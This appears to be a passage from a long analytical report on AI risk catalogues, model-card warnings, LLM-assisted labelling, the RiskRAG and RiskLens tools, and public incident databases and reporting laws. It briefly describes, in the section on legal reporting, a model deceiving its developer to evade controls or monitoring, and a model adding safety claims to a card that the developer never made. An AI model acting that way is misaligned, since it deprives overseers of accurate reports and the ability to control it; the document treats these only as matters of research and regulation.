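In the last check, the researchers found fewer than 29 wrong labels, under 1% of the catalogue. This seems to contradict the earlier checks, since about 460 labels would be wrong if GPT-4o had mislabelled 16% of the catalogue. The results probably differ because the methods did. In the earlier checks, a human chose a label and the researchers compared it with GPT-4o's choice. In the last one, the researchers judged whether existing labels were wrong. Someone who sees a defensible label is likely to accept it, even if they would have chosen another. The last check therefore shows that few labels are indefensible, but the 83% and 84% from the earlier checks are better guides to how often another coder would agree.

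### Risks that belong in two places

Rao and colleagues looked at the repository entries on which GPT-4o and the human coders disagreed, and concluded that these "were not necessarily errors". They pointed out, with three examples, that the domains overlap.

| Risk in the repository | Human coders | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content can spread false information, discrimination and private data | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
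| People use an ideal system for a purpose its creators did not intend | AI system safety | Malicious use |
| Anonymous actors can build up resources online, as the inventor of Bitcoin did | AI system safety | Malicious use |

In the first example they are clearly right, because the entry lists three kinds of harm and any single label leaves out two of them. Neither coder chose the privacy label. The second example depends on whether "unintended" implies bad intentions, which is unclear from the entry.

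The third disagreement looks more like an ordinary mistake. The entry's point is probably that an AI system could gather money and influence without revealing itself, as Bitcoin's anonymous inventor did. On that reading the inventor is only an example, but GPT-4o seems to have reacted to the suggestion of a shady person on the internet. Some of the disagreements are therefore real errors, and Rao and colleagues do not estimate how many.

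The human labels are not a perfect standard either. According to Slattery and colleagues, a single reviewer coded each risk, discussing it with the team where necessary, and placed any risk that spanned several domains in the most relevant one. They have not tested whether people outside the team would make the same choices. Unlike GPT-4o, they could leave an entry without a domain, and in the current version of the repository they did so for 13% of the entries, mostly because these were too vague or did not describe a risk. The catalogue also has vague entries, such as "makes mistakes" and "generates confusion", but GPT-4o had to assign each of them a domain.

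*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a later study by much the same MIT team, suggests how far human coders disagree. The team searched the public documents of 200 large companies for passages about AI risk and had a newer model, GPT-5.2, label each passage with every one of the 24 subdomains that applied. They measured agreement by dividing the number of labels both coders chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one coder chooses unequal performance and lack of robustness, and the other chooses only lack of robustness, they score 0.5. Average scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.76 between the model and a human, depending on the human, and from 0.48 to 0.64 between two humans.

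This task was harder than choosing one of seven domains for a short phrase, so the scores are not comparable with the 83%. The humans agreed with each other no better than they agreed with the model. The team's descriptions of its own scheme also differ. Saeri and colleagues write that the subdomains are meant to be mutually exclusive, while Slattery and colleagues write that many risks span several domains or subdomains.

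If a risk could have several labels, as Saeri and colleagues allowed, the Scottish accent problem would count as both discrimination and technical failure. The shares would then add up to more than 100%, making them slightly harder to read, but they would no longer depend on an arbitrary choice between labels.

The choice of taxonomy can substantially change the results. Rao and colleagues classified the same catalogue under both the MIT taxonomy and the older Google DeepMind taxonomy, which has no domain for technical failures. Discrimination and toxicity accounts for 44% of the risks under the MIT taxonomy, while the nearest DeepMind equivalent accounts for more than 62%, because GPT-4o put many risks there that had no suitable category.

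### What this means for comparing shares

Labelling errors matter less when the differences between sources are large. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 social science studies with 18 language models, and checked whether the models' labels led to the same statistical conclusions as human labels. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. Missing a real difference was more common than finding a false one. The error rate was highest, at nearly 70%, for results close to the threshold of statistical significance, and it fell as the differences grew.

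The 31% comes from tests of hypotheses about things like political speeches, so it does not carry over directly to a comparison of risk records. But the study shows that 84% agreement does not guarantee a correct conclusion. Baumann and colleagues also found that 100 human labels alone protected better against false positives than 100,000 labels from a model. Having two people independently label a few hundred randomly chosen warnings and incidents would be an inexpensive way to check the main results.

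Differences in labelling also complicate comparisons between the repository and the other two records. Rao and colleagues kept the MIT team's human labels for the repository but used GPT-4o's labels for the developers' warnings and the incidents. When they tried GPT-4o on the repository, it placed 32 of the 967 entries (3.3%) under malicious use although the human coders had put them elsewhere. It presumably also missed some that the human coders had placed there, which would offset part of the excess. A gap of two or three percentage points between the repository and either of the other records could therefore be due entirely to who did the labelling.

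## What the catalogue contains and what it has been used for

Four in five entries in the catalogue fall into two of the seven domains: discrimination and toxicity, and AI system safety, failures and limitations. The entry counts below are calculated from the shares.

| Domain | Share | Entries | What developers write about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44% | about 1,260 | Biased training data, offensive output |
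| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37% | about 1,060 | Bugs, inefficiency, poor output |
| Misinformation | 10% | about 290 | Invented or inaccurate facts |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4% | about 115 | Illegal activity, human rights violations |
| Privacy and security | 3% | about 85 | Vulnerable code, memorised training data |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | under 2% | under 57 | Computing resources, legal compliance |
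| Overreliance and human agency | under 2% | under 57 | Use in healthcare, treating a model as a person |

Nearly all of the second domain is a single subdomain, lack of capability or robustness, which consists of reports that a model does something badly and makes up 35% of the whole catalogue. Developers rarely mention wider effects on society. Environmental harm, inequality and the concentration of power each account for 0.1% to 0.3% of their warnings, or about three to nine of the 2,863 entries.

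Rao and colleagues give the share for exposure to toxic content as 8% in one place and 12% in another. Only 12% brings the total for discrimination and toxicity to 44%, because the other two subdomains are unfair discrimination (24%) and unequal performance across groups (8%).

The other problem, which is harder to resolve, is that the paper gives the same shares, 44% and 37%, for the two largest domains in both the catalogue and the 37,401 warnings that include repeats. The list with repeats is thirteen times as long as the catalogue, and the shares would match only if developers had copied warnings from every domain at about the same rate. That is possible, but the paper may have used figures calculated for one list to describe both.

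### From "makes mistakes" to 128 tokens

The entries vary enormously in how much they tell a user.

| Entry, or the key words in it | What a user learns |
|---|---|
| "makes mistakes" | Nothing, since every model does |
| "is not immune from issues that plague modern large language models" | That the developer has heard of these issues |
| "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly" | To be careful, but not about what |
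| "biases toward anime female characters" | What to look for in the model's output |
| "jpeg artifacts" | That the model does worse on heavily compressed images |
| "texts longer than 128 tokens" | The length at which to split a text |

The most useful entries usually describe technical limits, while the vague ones tend to concern people and society. For example, someone who knows that a model struggles beyond 128 tokens can work around the problem in a few minutes.

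One author coded the extracted risks by hand and discussed the codes with a second author. They identified five themes. The table shows two of them. Many entries are ambiguous, and the level of detail ranges from whole classes of models to a single label, such as an emotion classifier's trouble with "fear". A third theme is repetition. Developers phrase their warnings in many ways but repeatedly mention bias, accuracy, harmful content, privacy and technical limits, so the catalogue contains far fewer than 2,863 distinct risks.

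The fourth theme is caution about deployment. Many entries contain advice against relying on a model without human oversight, such as that it "should not be used as a substitute for professional legal advice". This advice is sensible, but it does not belong in a list of risks. The underlying risk in this example would be that the model gets the law wrong and someone loses a case.

The last theme, interdisciplinary concerns, is the least convincing. Its entries range from code generation to ethical decisions, and Rao and colleagues infer that developers see these problems as "systemic and interconnected". But the entries come from thousands of cards, and a developer who warns about buggy code and another who warns about stereotypes may each have thought about only one problem.

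### Models that handle images and sound

The risks developers warn about depend partly on the kinds of models they publish. Language models make up 62% of the models on Hugging Face, and researchers have long associated them with bias and false statements, which helps to explain the large share of risks that concern discrimination. Only 9% of the risks come from models that take non-text input, and 17% from models that produce non-text output.

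Models with non-text input account for 20% of the privacy and security entries and 22% of the socioeconomic and environmental ones, more than double their 9% share of the catalogue. Models that accept several kinds of input at once, such as a photograph with a question about it, account for 14% of the misuse entries and 13% of the privacy and security entries. One plausible reason for the high privacy and security shares is that a photograph or a recording can identify a person in a way that a sentence usually doesn't.

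These percentages are based on few entries. On the counts above, 14% of the misuse entries is about 16, and 22% of the socioeconomic entries is at most 12. These are enough to suggest where a developer of an image or speech model should look, but a few model cards that list many risks could have produced them.

### Changes between 2022 and 2024

Rao and colleagues also built a smaller catalogue from the cards that were on the site in October 2022. It has 474 entries from 322 cards. They report that the mix of risks was fairly stable over the two years, except that discrimination overtook system failures as the largest domain, misinformation fell by a factor of three, misuse rose fourfold, and privacy and security rose sixfold.

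The 2022 shares in the next table are worked out backwards from those multiples, and the ranges show the uncertainty from having only 474 entries.

| Domain | 2022 share | 2022 entries | 95% range for 2022 | 2024 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | about 30% | about 140 | 26–34% | 10% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | about 1% | about 5 | 0.5–2.4% | 4% |
| Privacy and security | about 0.5% | 2 or 3 | 0.2–1.8% | 3% |

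Misinformation's share of entries fell by too much to be chance, although the 2024 catalogue has about twice as many misinformation entries as the earlier one. The increases in misuse and in privacy and security are probably real too, but their sizes are very uncertain. Misuse could have risen by a factor of anywhere from about 1.5 to 9. The sixfold increase in privacy and security starts from two or three entries, so a couple of doubtful labels in 2022 could halve or double it.

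Even these ranges are too narrow, because they are calculated as if every entry were independent. Several entries can come from the same card, and all five misuse entries in 2022 might come from one or two careful developers. It's also possible that near-duplicates were merged by hand only in the 2024 list, since the paper mentions no such step for 2022. If near-duplicates were more common in some domains than in others, merging them would by itself have changed the shares.

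The paper's claim that concerns about discrimination have "more than doubled since 2022" also does not fit its other findings. If this refers to their share, it was below 22% in 2022, lower than misinformation's share of about 30%. But the paper ranks discrimination second that year, behind only system failures, so the increase was probably smaller.

The spread of multimodal models, which went from almost none to about 2%, can explain only a little of the growth in misuse and privacy warnings, although Rao and colleagues suggest that the growth reflects it. Without the 16 or so misuse entries from models with multimodal input, misuse would still make up about 3.5% of the catalogue. Image generators may have contributed more, because most of them take plain text as input and so do not count as multimodal here.

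### RiskRAG: a draft made from other developers' warnings

The paper presenting the catalogue suggests that auditors could use it to look up known faults of a named model, companies could use it to check compliance, and developers could use it to prompt their own thinking. The risk texts behind the catalogue already have one working application, the report-drafting tool RiskRAG.

The "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, a method in which a program first looks up relevant documents and a language model then writes from them. The developer supplies a description of the model, and RiskRAG does the following:

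1. It finds the ten model cards whose descriptions are most similar, and the most similar events among 649 from AIID.
2. GPT-4o turns the warnings and events into short risk phrases and adapts them to the new model. For example, a warning about cultures that use non-English languages becomes one about non-Chinese languages if the model learned from Chinese text.
3. Another program proposes four likely uses of the model, and RiskRAG matches each risk to a use.
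4. It collects advice from similar cards on how to reduce each risk.
5. It puts the risks in order of priority.

The incidents cover risks that the model cards leave out, chiefly harm that arises when people use a model. Most news reports don't name the model involved, so RiskRAG matches incidents to models by model type. For instance, a report that people had used Meta's Llama to build sexually explicit and violent chatbots also counts as a warning about other text generators.

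This approach assumes that similar models have similar faults, which is often true, particularly if one derives from the other. But suppose a developer publishes a new speech recognition model, and several of the ten nearest cards warn of poor results on Scottish accents. Because the procedure never runs the model, the draft will probably repeat that warning even if the developer trained the model on thousands of hours of Glaswegian radio.

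Rao and colleagues tested the drafts against 215 popular cards with risk sections of their own. With ten similar cards, RiskRAG recovered 75% of the risks that the developers had listed, but only 20% of its suggestions matched anything on the card. So if a developer had listed four risks, a typical draft would include three of them among about fifteen suggestions. (These figures are for the first version of the list, before the program drops or adapts risks that don't fit.)

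The other twelve suggestions are not necessarily wrong, since most cards are incomplete. The researchers read the results for the ten most downloaded models and judged most of the additional risks relevant. For example, the card for Google's flan-t5-large mentioned biased training data and harmful content, and RiskRAG added invented facts, unsupported languages and malicious use. But these risks apply to almost any language model, so a tool could score well on relevance by giving every language model the same list.

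### What the user studies measured

In the first of two studies, 50 AI developers imagined wanting to use a language model in hiring, either to rank candidates or to answer questions about their résumés. They wrote an email that asked their manager for approval and candidly described the risks. Each developer saw a RiskRAG report for one model and the risk sections of the original model card for another, and 74% preferred the RiskRAG report.

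They rated it higher on a five-point scale for covering a wide range of risks (4.46 against 3.40) and for offering clear ways to reduce them (4.08 against 3.08). Their ratings of the two reports' relevance to the hiring task did not differ significantly, although one of the tool's main aims was to fit risks to a particular use.

The second study included people who read model documentation less often: 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media workers. They chose between two models, either for describing photographs on a news website or for subtitling broadcasts, and explained their choice. They chose once from a short description and again after reading a risk report and an account of a past incident.

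| Group | Preferred RiskRAG | Quality of explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 58% | Significantly better with RiskRAG |
| Designers | 63% | Significantly better with RiskRAG |
| Media professionals | 70% | Better, but not significantly |

The preferences are weaker than in the first study. The 58% figure for developers represents 22 of 38 people, which could easily happen by chance if developers were evenly split. Developers had the most experience with AI, so they were best placed to notice a dubious risk, though the gap between them and the media professionals could also be due to chance. Rao and colleagues point to familiarity instead, because some participants who chose the ordinary card said they were used to that format or wanted fuller explanations.

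The better explanations are good evidence that the reports gave people more material to use. Three authors scored each explanation by counting the risks and remedies it mentioned and by rating its argument. A longer list of risks helps raise both counts, whether or not the risks are real.

The RiskRAG paper also concludes that RiskRAG makes people more cautious, because participants became less confident after reading its reports. But participants also became less confident after reading ordinary model cards, and the difference between the two decreases was not statistically significant.

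Neither study shows that the reports are accurate. In the first, participants rated the RiskRAG report as more reliable, but they could not test the models and could only judge whether the report sounded reliable. In the second, the researchers paired models of similar quality so that there was no right answer, and a report therefore could not make anyone's choice better or worse. Participants in both studies might have responded just as favorably to a fluent report with three false warnings.

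RiskRAG wrongly listed creating misleading images as a risk of one model, which only describes images. The direct evidence on accuracy comes from three of the paper's authors, who rated the relevance of the risks for eight models at 4.75 out of 5 on average. They explain that they could not recruit enough outside experts on particular models. A better test would be to take models with known faults, hide the documentation, and count how many of those faults appear in the drafts and how many faults in the drafts are false.

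Still, the comparison is with the cards developers now provide, which some participants criticized harshly. One said that ordinary cards "pretend like they're conveying actual information".

### RiskLens: past incidents for a new product

*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a newer tool that uses past incidents instead of developers' warnings. It takes a description of a new AI product and suggests five incidents that the product's makers should know about, chosen from 2,034 incidents in AIAAIC, a public collection similar to AIID.

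GPT-4o first describes every product and incident by the same eight features, including the type of technology, the field of use, the intended users and the kind of output. The score for a pair is then

score = σ(β₁m₁ + … + β₈m₈ + βₜs + b)

where each m is 1 if the product and the incident share that feature and 0 if they don't, s measures how similar the two descriptions are, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The weights β come from training. A shared type of technology counts most (1.18), and a shared way of interacting with the system, such as voice, counts least (0.49).

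For Selzy, an email marketing tool, RiskLens suggested a case in which researchers used ChatGPT to write convincing phishing emails. A simpler program that compared only the wording of the descriptions suggested an incident in which Amazon's Alexa proposed a dangerous physical challenge. The phishing case is more useful to a company whose product writes and sends emails.

GPT-4o judged RiskLens's suggestion to be better in 86% of 246 such comparisons, but RiskLens was trained on 50,000 relevance ratings from GPT-4o. The result therefore shows mainly that RiskLens learned to match GPT-4o's relevance ratings. Tang and colleagues checked 50 of the verdicts against a human rater, one of the authors, who agreed with 86% of them. This makes the result more credible, though a rater from outside the team would have been better.

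They then asked 21 people with AI experience to plan a risk assessment before and after using RiskLens. The participants rated their second plans higher on all eleven measures, including completeness and confidence. The study had no control group, so some of the improvement may have come from making a second attempt. Several participants wanted to know about a product's safeguards and the law in its country, because an incident caused by missing consent is of little relevance to a company that already obtains it. The researchers added 13 features in response, and the win rate rose to 91%. But they had also added the participants' concerns to GPT-4o's judging criteria, so some of that rise was to be expected.

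RiskLens links each suggestion to sources on the original event, so a sceptical reader can check what happened and decide whether it could happen again. This is a clear advantage over a list of warnings, where a phrase such as "generates confusion" gives the reader nothing to check.

### When software writes the cards

Tools like these could fill many of the blank risk sections on Hugging Face. They would also change what a future catalogue measures, because a warning on a card would no longer show that a developer had thought of it.

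Toma and colleagues provide some evidence of what machine-written cards would look like. They had a Google model rearrange 48 detailed cards into the standard template, with strict instructions to add nothing. The output mostly followed these instructions, but in 15 of the 48 cards the model added or distorted something in the section on ethical considerations. Only the list of intended users had as many errors. In ten cards the model copied the template's description of what the ethical section should contain, and in the card for DeepSeek-V2-Chat it added general claims about safety practices that the developer had never made.

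These errors are concentrated in just the part of the card that a risk catalogue draws on.

In a second experiment, a newer Google model wrote cards for the same 48 models from scratch, using their files and any research papers. A panel of language models found no factual errors in 26 of the cards (54%) and one to three faulty sections in each of the others. The model could also answer that it had insufficient information, and it did so for some of the caveats. Twelve of the generated cards had no caveats, compared with 3 of the developers' own. This suggests that some of what developers know about their models' faults appears only in the cards they write.

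RiskRAG would fill that gap with warnings from other models' cards, which could greatly inflate the counts. If one card in ten mentions a certain risk, and RiskRAG picks ten typical cards and keeps everything it finds, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one of them mentions it. A risk on one card in a hundred would appear in about 10% of drafts. Both warnings would become several times more common without any developer having observed the fault. GPT-4o would also reword them for each model, so a search for exact copies would miss the repetition.

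The comparison with incidents would also become less reliable. RiskRAG takes some of its risks from AIID and ranks them near the top, so cards based on its drafts would warn of more fraud and misuse. In a later catalogue, developers might then appear to have become much better at anticipating real harm, even though the drafts had copied these risks from incidents already reported in the news.

Developers are supposed to edit RiskRAG's drafts. A developer who deletes the irrelevant risks and adds a few from experience would produce a better card than most on Hugging Face today. It would help whoever compiles the next catalogue if developers marked which warnings came from a tool and which from their own tests. Hugging Face could add a field for this to its template.

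## How incident databases and risk repositories gather their entries

A developer can put any warning on a model card without anyone's approval. Editors, reviewers or programs screen entries in incident databases and the MIT AI Risk Repository, and their rules strongly affect which harms appear. By September 2026 the three main public incident databases together listed about 9,000 incidents, at least two-thirds of which were missing from the AI Incident Database (AIID).

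### From news report to incident record

The first compilers of the AI Incident Database (AIID) searched Google for keywords and read the promising links in the first three pages of results, according to its history page. They left out hypothetical and academic cases, and those that had caused no real harm. AIID now relies on submissions from the public and experts, and Sidhu and colleagues note that it has a leaderboard to encourage people to send more.

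Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, explain what editors do with a submission. One of their examples is an emergency motion that the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed in a bankruptcy case, and that contained legal errors generated by AI. Under their rules, a news article about the motion goes through four steps:

1. Someone submits the article through a web form, with its address, title, author, date and full text. AIID stores it as a report, which means a source document.
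2. An editor searches for an existing record of the event. If there is one, the article becomes an additional report on that incident.
3. If the event is new, the editor decides whether it qualifies as an incident.
4. The editor writes the incident record, with a cautious title, a date, a description of about 500 characters, and lists of who built the AI system, who used it and who suffered harm.

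The editor dates the incident to the filing of the motion, even if the article appeared weeks later, and lists the law firm as the user of the AI system and the parties to the case as those harmed. The editor must not guess which company built the tool, for instance from the firm's list of clients. If the judge later fines the firm, the editor adds the ruling to the same record as a response, not as a second incident.

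To decide whether an event qualifies, editors ask five questions:

- Is there a specific event?
- Can they identify an AI system, even if they don't know the exact model?
- Did the AI system help to cause the harm?
- Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

To judge cause, editors consider whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a company collects employees' data for an AI project and exposes it through ordinary carelessness with access controls, the leak does not qualify. The harm must also be more than inconvenience, so a chatbot outage that thousands of users complain about is not an incident unless it does serious damage, such as interrupting emergency care. If a lawyer at Sullivan & Cromwell had caught the errors in a private draft, AIID would normally have no incident to record.

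Some submissions to AIID describe a danger but no actual incident, such as a paper showing that a type of model is vulnerable to a theoretical attack. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) reported that a backlog of these submissions had built up in the two years after AIID's public launch. They proposed a separate category, called issues, because such reports still help people understand where AI could do harm.

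Editors record what the sources allege without investigating whether it is true, and add words such as "reportedly" where the facts are in dispute. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty about the cause, extent and severity of harm is unavoidable.

### AIAAIC and the OECD monitor

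AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also depends on submissions and human review, but it has a wider scope, covering controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation that nobody would call AI. It started in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*, and later became a public resource. According to its submission form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, AIAAIC is particularly interested in cases of demonstrable harm and in cases where secrecy about a system contributed to a backlash. A public dispute over a secret school admissions formula could therefore qualify before anyone had shown that the formula cost a pupil a place.

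The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws its entries from news articles and needs no submissions. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the articles come from Event Registry, a service that processes more than 150,000 of them a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of these events a day relate to AI. A small language model, GPT-4o mini, discards the ones that seem irrelevant, and the larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and unrelated events. The overview puts the number that remain at around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

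GPT-4o then classifies each article separately, and the event takes the label given to most of its articles. If GPT-4o first labelled an event an incident but labels two of its three articles as hazards, the event becomes a hazard. Another model uses three articles from different outlets to write the summary and add details such as the type of harm and the country. To avoid duplicates, the program finds the ten existing events with the most similar summaries, and a language model decides whether any of them belongs with the new one.

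This makes the monitor much faster than a team of editors, but it handles long-running stories badly. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that it is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. A report of a lawsuit filed a year after a crash would be added to the existing incident in AIID but could easily become a new incident in the monitor.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combines the three collections and counts 9,001 incidents recorded between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from AIID and AIAAIC, including any that also appeared in the OECD monitor. The other 6,129 (68%) came from the monitor, and the researchers found no record of them in either of the hand-edited databases.

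The true overlap is probably somewhat larger. The researchers mainly looked for duplicates among records with similar wording and dates no more than 45 days apart, and had a language model judge which described the same incident. They told it to keep records separate when in doubt, because losing an incident to a wrong match is worse than leaving a duplicate. They also had a language model discard events in the monitor that had not caused harm, but did not filter AIID and AIAAIC records this way, so the total may still include some near misses from those two databases.

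### When a near miss counts

Whether an event counts as an incident depends on the database's definition. In an example from Atherton and McGregor, a fraudster uses a cloned voice to impersonate a relative and persuades someone to transfer money, but a bank employee becomes suspicious and stops the payment. AIID counts this as an incident if a source documents the attempt and how the employee stopped it. The OECD counts it as a hazard, unless the shock harmed the victim's health. AIAAIC's definition, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, covers public events that cause "or potentially" cause harm, so it would include this case.

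| What happens | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The victim sends the money | Incident | Incident | Fits the definition |
| A bank employee stops the payment | Incident | Hazard | Fits the definition |
| The cloning software refuses to copy the voice | Usually no entry | Possibly a hazard | Unclear |

AIID treats the refusal differently because it counts a near miss only if something outside the system intervened. It would record an incident if a worker cut the power to a robot that was moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detected the fault and shut itself down, since the safeguard worked as intended. This rule is reasonable, but it means that AIID contains little information about which safeguards work.

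In other fields where accidents can be deadly, organisations routinely collect reports of near misses because these reveal dangers before anyone gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used equivalent for AI.

### What the databases miss

All three databases depend heavily on the news, but journalists never hear about most harm. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), Atherton calls all the world's reporting "a fraction of the lived realities of everybody experiencing AI harms". AIID also misses many of the stories that journalists do write, because nobody submits them.

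News coverage also changes over time. Reported incidents rose by 50% a year between 2022 and 2024, and Atherton attributes part of the increase to closer media scrutiny of AI. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts its monitor's entries into 14 themes and describes whether each theme's share of media coverage is rising, falling or intermittent, not whether the harm itself is rising or falling.

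Atherton and McGregor expect AIID to over-represent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and stories in English, and to under-represent harm to marginalised groups and harm inside private organisations. For example, a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance in San Francisco will probably get an entry, while welfare software that wrongly delays payments in a small town in Bolivia probably won't, even if it does more damage.

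Searching in more languages would help with part of this. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) searched 674 million articles from a public archive of web news, 8.8 million articles in Chinese, and trending topics on Chinese platforms such as Weibo and Douyin. It also included AIID's and AIAAIC's records. But to group reports about the same incident, it required each article to identify an actor, a type of event, an AI system, and a time or place, and it set aside articles that discussed a risk more generally.

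That requirement excludes slow harm in any language. Suppose a company's hiring software ranks women slightly too low for five years. Each rejected applicant gets an ordinary rejection and has no reason to suspect the software, so there is no event to report until someone leaks a document or files a lawsuit. If a researcher finds a statistical disparity but no identifiable decisions behind it, AIID's editors file the finding as an issue. Simon Mylius, an MIT researcher who works on classifying incidents, told Booth that privacy problems, eroding rights and misinformation are less obvious in any single incident but "add up to quite significant harms overall".

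Incident counts can also understate very large harms. Booth cites an estimate that xAI's chatbot Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or about 160,000 a day, after an update in late December 2025. AIID's editors may record a bounded episode like this as one incident and add separate incidents for individual cases worth finding on their own, but they avoid creating one for every image.

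The reports often lack the detail needed for a comparison with model cards. More than a third of AIID's incidents since 2023 involve an unknown developer. Atherton gives the example of scams on Facebook and Instagram, where reporters name Meta, which owns both platforms, but not the tool that made the fake video.

Atherton and McGregor advise against using incident counts to compare the safety of different systems without knowing how much people use each one. A chatbot with 50 incidents and a billion users may well be safer than one with five incidents and a million users.

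### Reports required by law

Governments can require companies to report incidents that journalists would never hear about. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, but not near misses. According to Sidhu and colleagues, serious incidents involve much the same kinds of harm as the OECD's definition of an incident, but harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and disruption of critical infrastructure must be serious and irreversible. The deadline for reporting is 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for most other cases.

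California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". Most of these involve death, injury or a catastrophe, for example if a developer loses control of a model and someone dies. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Developers must report this even if nobody gets hurt, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it. They have 15 days to inform the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority if people are in imminent danger. New York has adopted the same definition, though an earlier version of its law would have required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

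These laws will do little to fill the gaps in the public databases. Reports under the AI Act go to market surveillance authorities, not the public, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, and most harm falls below the reporting thresholds. The fraudsters who impersonated a Toronto immigration lawyer would probably not have triggered a report under either law, even if they had targeted people in Paris or Los Angeles.

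Companies can also report only what they notice. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Some researchers therefore want mandatory reporting of all incidents and near misses, which would reveal many small harms that add up. It would also create more work for companies and for the officials who have to read the reports.

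### How a language model labels AIID

AIID's records describe what happened but do not sort the incidents into one complete set of classes. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* shows several schemes that outside groups have contributed, including the MIT one. Classifying every incident by hand takes a lot of time, so Mylius built a tool that does it with a language model. It became the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,600 incidents according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*

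*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that classifies incidents in two steps. First, a language model (a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet) reads all the reports on an incident, summarises them, lists the harms, and assigns a risk domain, a subdomain and a cause. In a separate request, the model rates the severity of ten kinds of harm, from physical injury to privacy infringement. For this step it receives only the structured list of harms, because commentary in the news reports had led it to misjudge some cases. The tool stores a short justification for each decision, so a reader who disagrees with a label can check the reasoning.

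The severity ratings fill a gap in the MIT domains, which sort incidents by type of risk and have no class for physical injury, financial loss or property damage. Weighting incidents by severity would clearly improve a comparison by domain if the ratings were reliable. Mylius's spot checks in 2025 suggested that the ratings for about 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points.

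The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful test. Two experts independently classified 10 incidents, at least one from each of the seven domains, using only the reports in AIID. They then discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus. Eight language models classified the same incidents, and the researchers compared the models' answers with the consensus.

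For severity, they measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − D/E

D is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores, and E is the average squared difference if their scores were paired at random. Squaring makes large disagreements count for much more, so scores of 2 and 3 add 1 to the total, while scores of 1 and 4 add 9. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

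The two experts' ratings of severity had a kappa of only 0.31, conventionally called "fair", which means their squared disagreement was 69% of what random pairing would produce. The result comes from 100 ratings, ten for each incident. Most incidents probably involve only a few of the ten kinds of harm, so most ratings may have been at the bottom of the scale. When ratings cluster like that, a few disagreements can lower kappa considerably. Still, if two experts with the same reports and instructions differ this much, weighting incidents by one model's severity scores would be premature.

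The experts agreed more, at 0.56, on which of the AI Act's risk levels applied to each incident, but the models did badly, and four of the eight agreed with the consensus less than chance would predict. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 read the models' reasoning and suggest five clarifications to the instructions. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the agreement between the experts on every scheme, including the seven domains.

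This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers improved the instructions using the same 10 incidents they then tested them on, and one incident changes the domain score by 10 percentage points. The comparison also favours the models, because it scores them against the experts' consensus and the experts against each other. Suppose two experts agree on six incidents out of ten and settle each of the other four by adopting one expert's label. On average, each expert then matches the consensus on eight. A model as good as the experts would also match it on about eight, and would seem to beat their score of six.

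The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls the study a pilot. It plans a larger study, with some incidents held back for testing, before it reclassifies the whole database. Rao and colleagues did not use the tracker's labels in their comparison.

### How the repository selects its frameworks

The repository collects frameworks, which are documents that classify AI risks. Slattery and colleagues started with 17,288 records from academic databases, citations and expert suggestions. They screened titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that uses machine learning to estimate when further reading is unlikely to turn up anything relevant. They stopped screening after 7,945 records, read 91 documents in full and accepted 43. The team has since accepted 31 of another 122 documents recommended by experts, for a total of 74.

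The repository depends more on personal recommendations than readers would expect from its description as a systematic review. Experts suggested 9 of the original 43 frameworks and all 31 of the later ones, or 54% of the total. The database search produced 21 (28%), and the remaining 13 came from following citations. Recommendations are a sensible way to keep up with a fast-moving field, but they favour documents that the team's contacts have already read.

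The team excluded documents about a single category of risk, so it would accept a general survey with one line on fraud but not a detailed study of voice-cloning fraud. This helps to explain why many entries are abstract. Of the 74 accepted frameworks, 93% were published after 2020 and 26 are preprints.

### From framework to coded risk

The team copied the categories and subcategories of risk from each framework. "Privacy risks" can be one entry, and "Compromising privacy by leaking sensitive information" another. A framework that divides five categories into four subcategories each contributes 25 entries, while one that covers the same ground in five broad categories contributes five. The number of entries on a subject therefore partly reflects how finely authors divide it.

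Besides a domain and a subdomain, the team gave each entry three labels that describe its cause:

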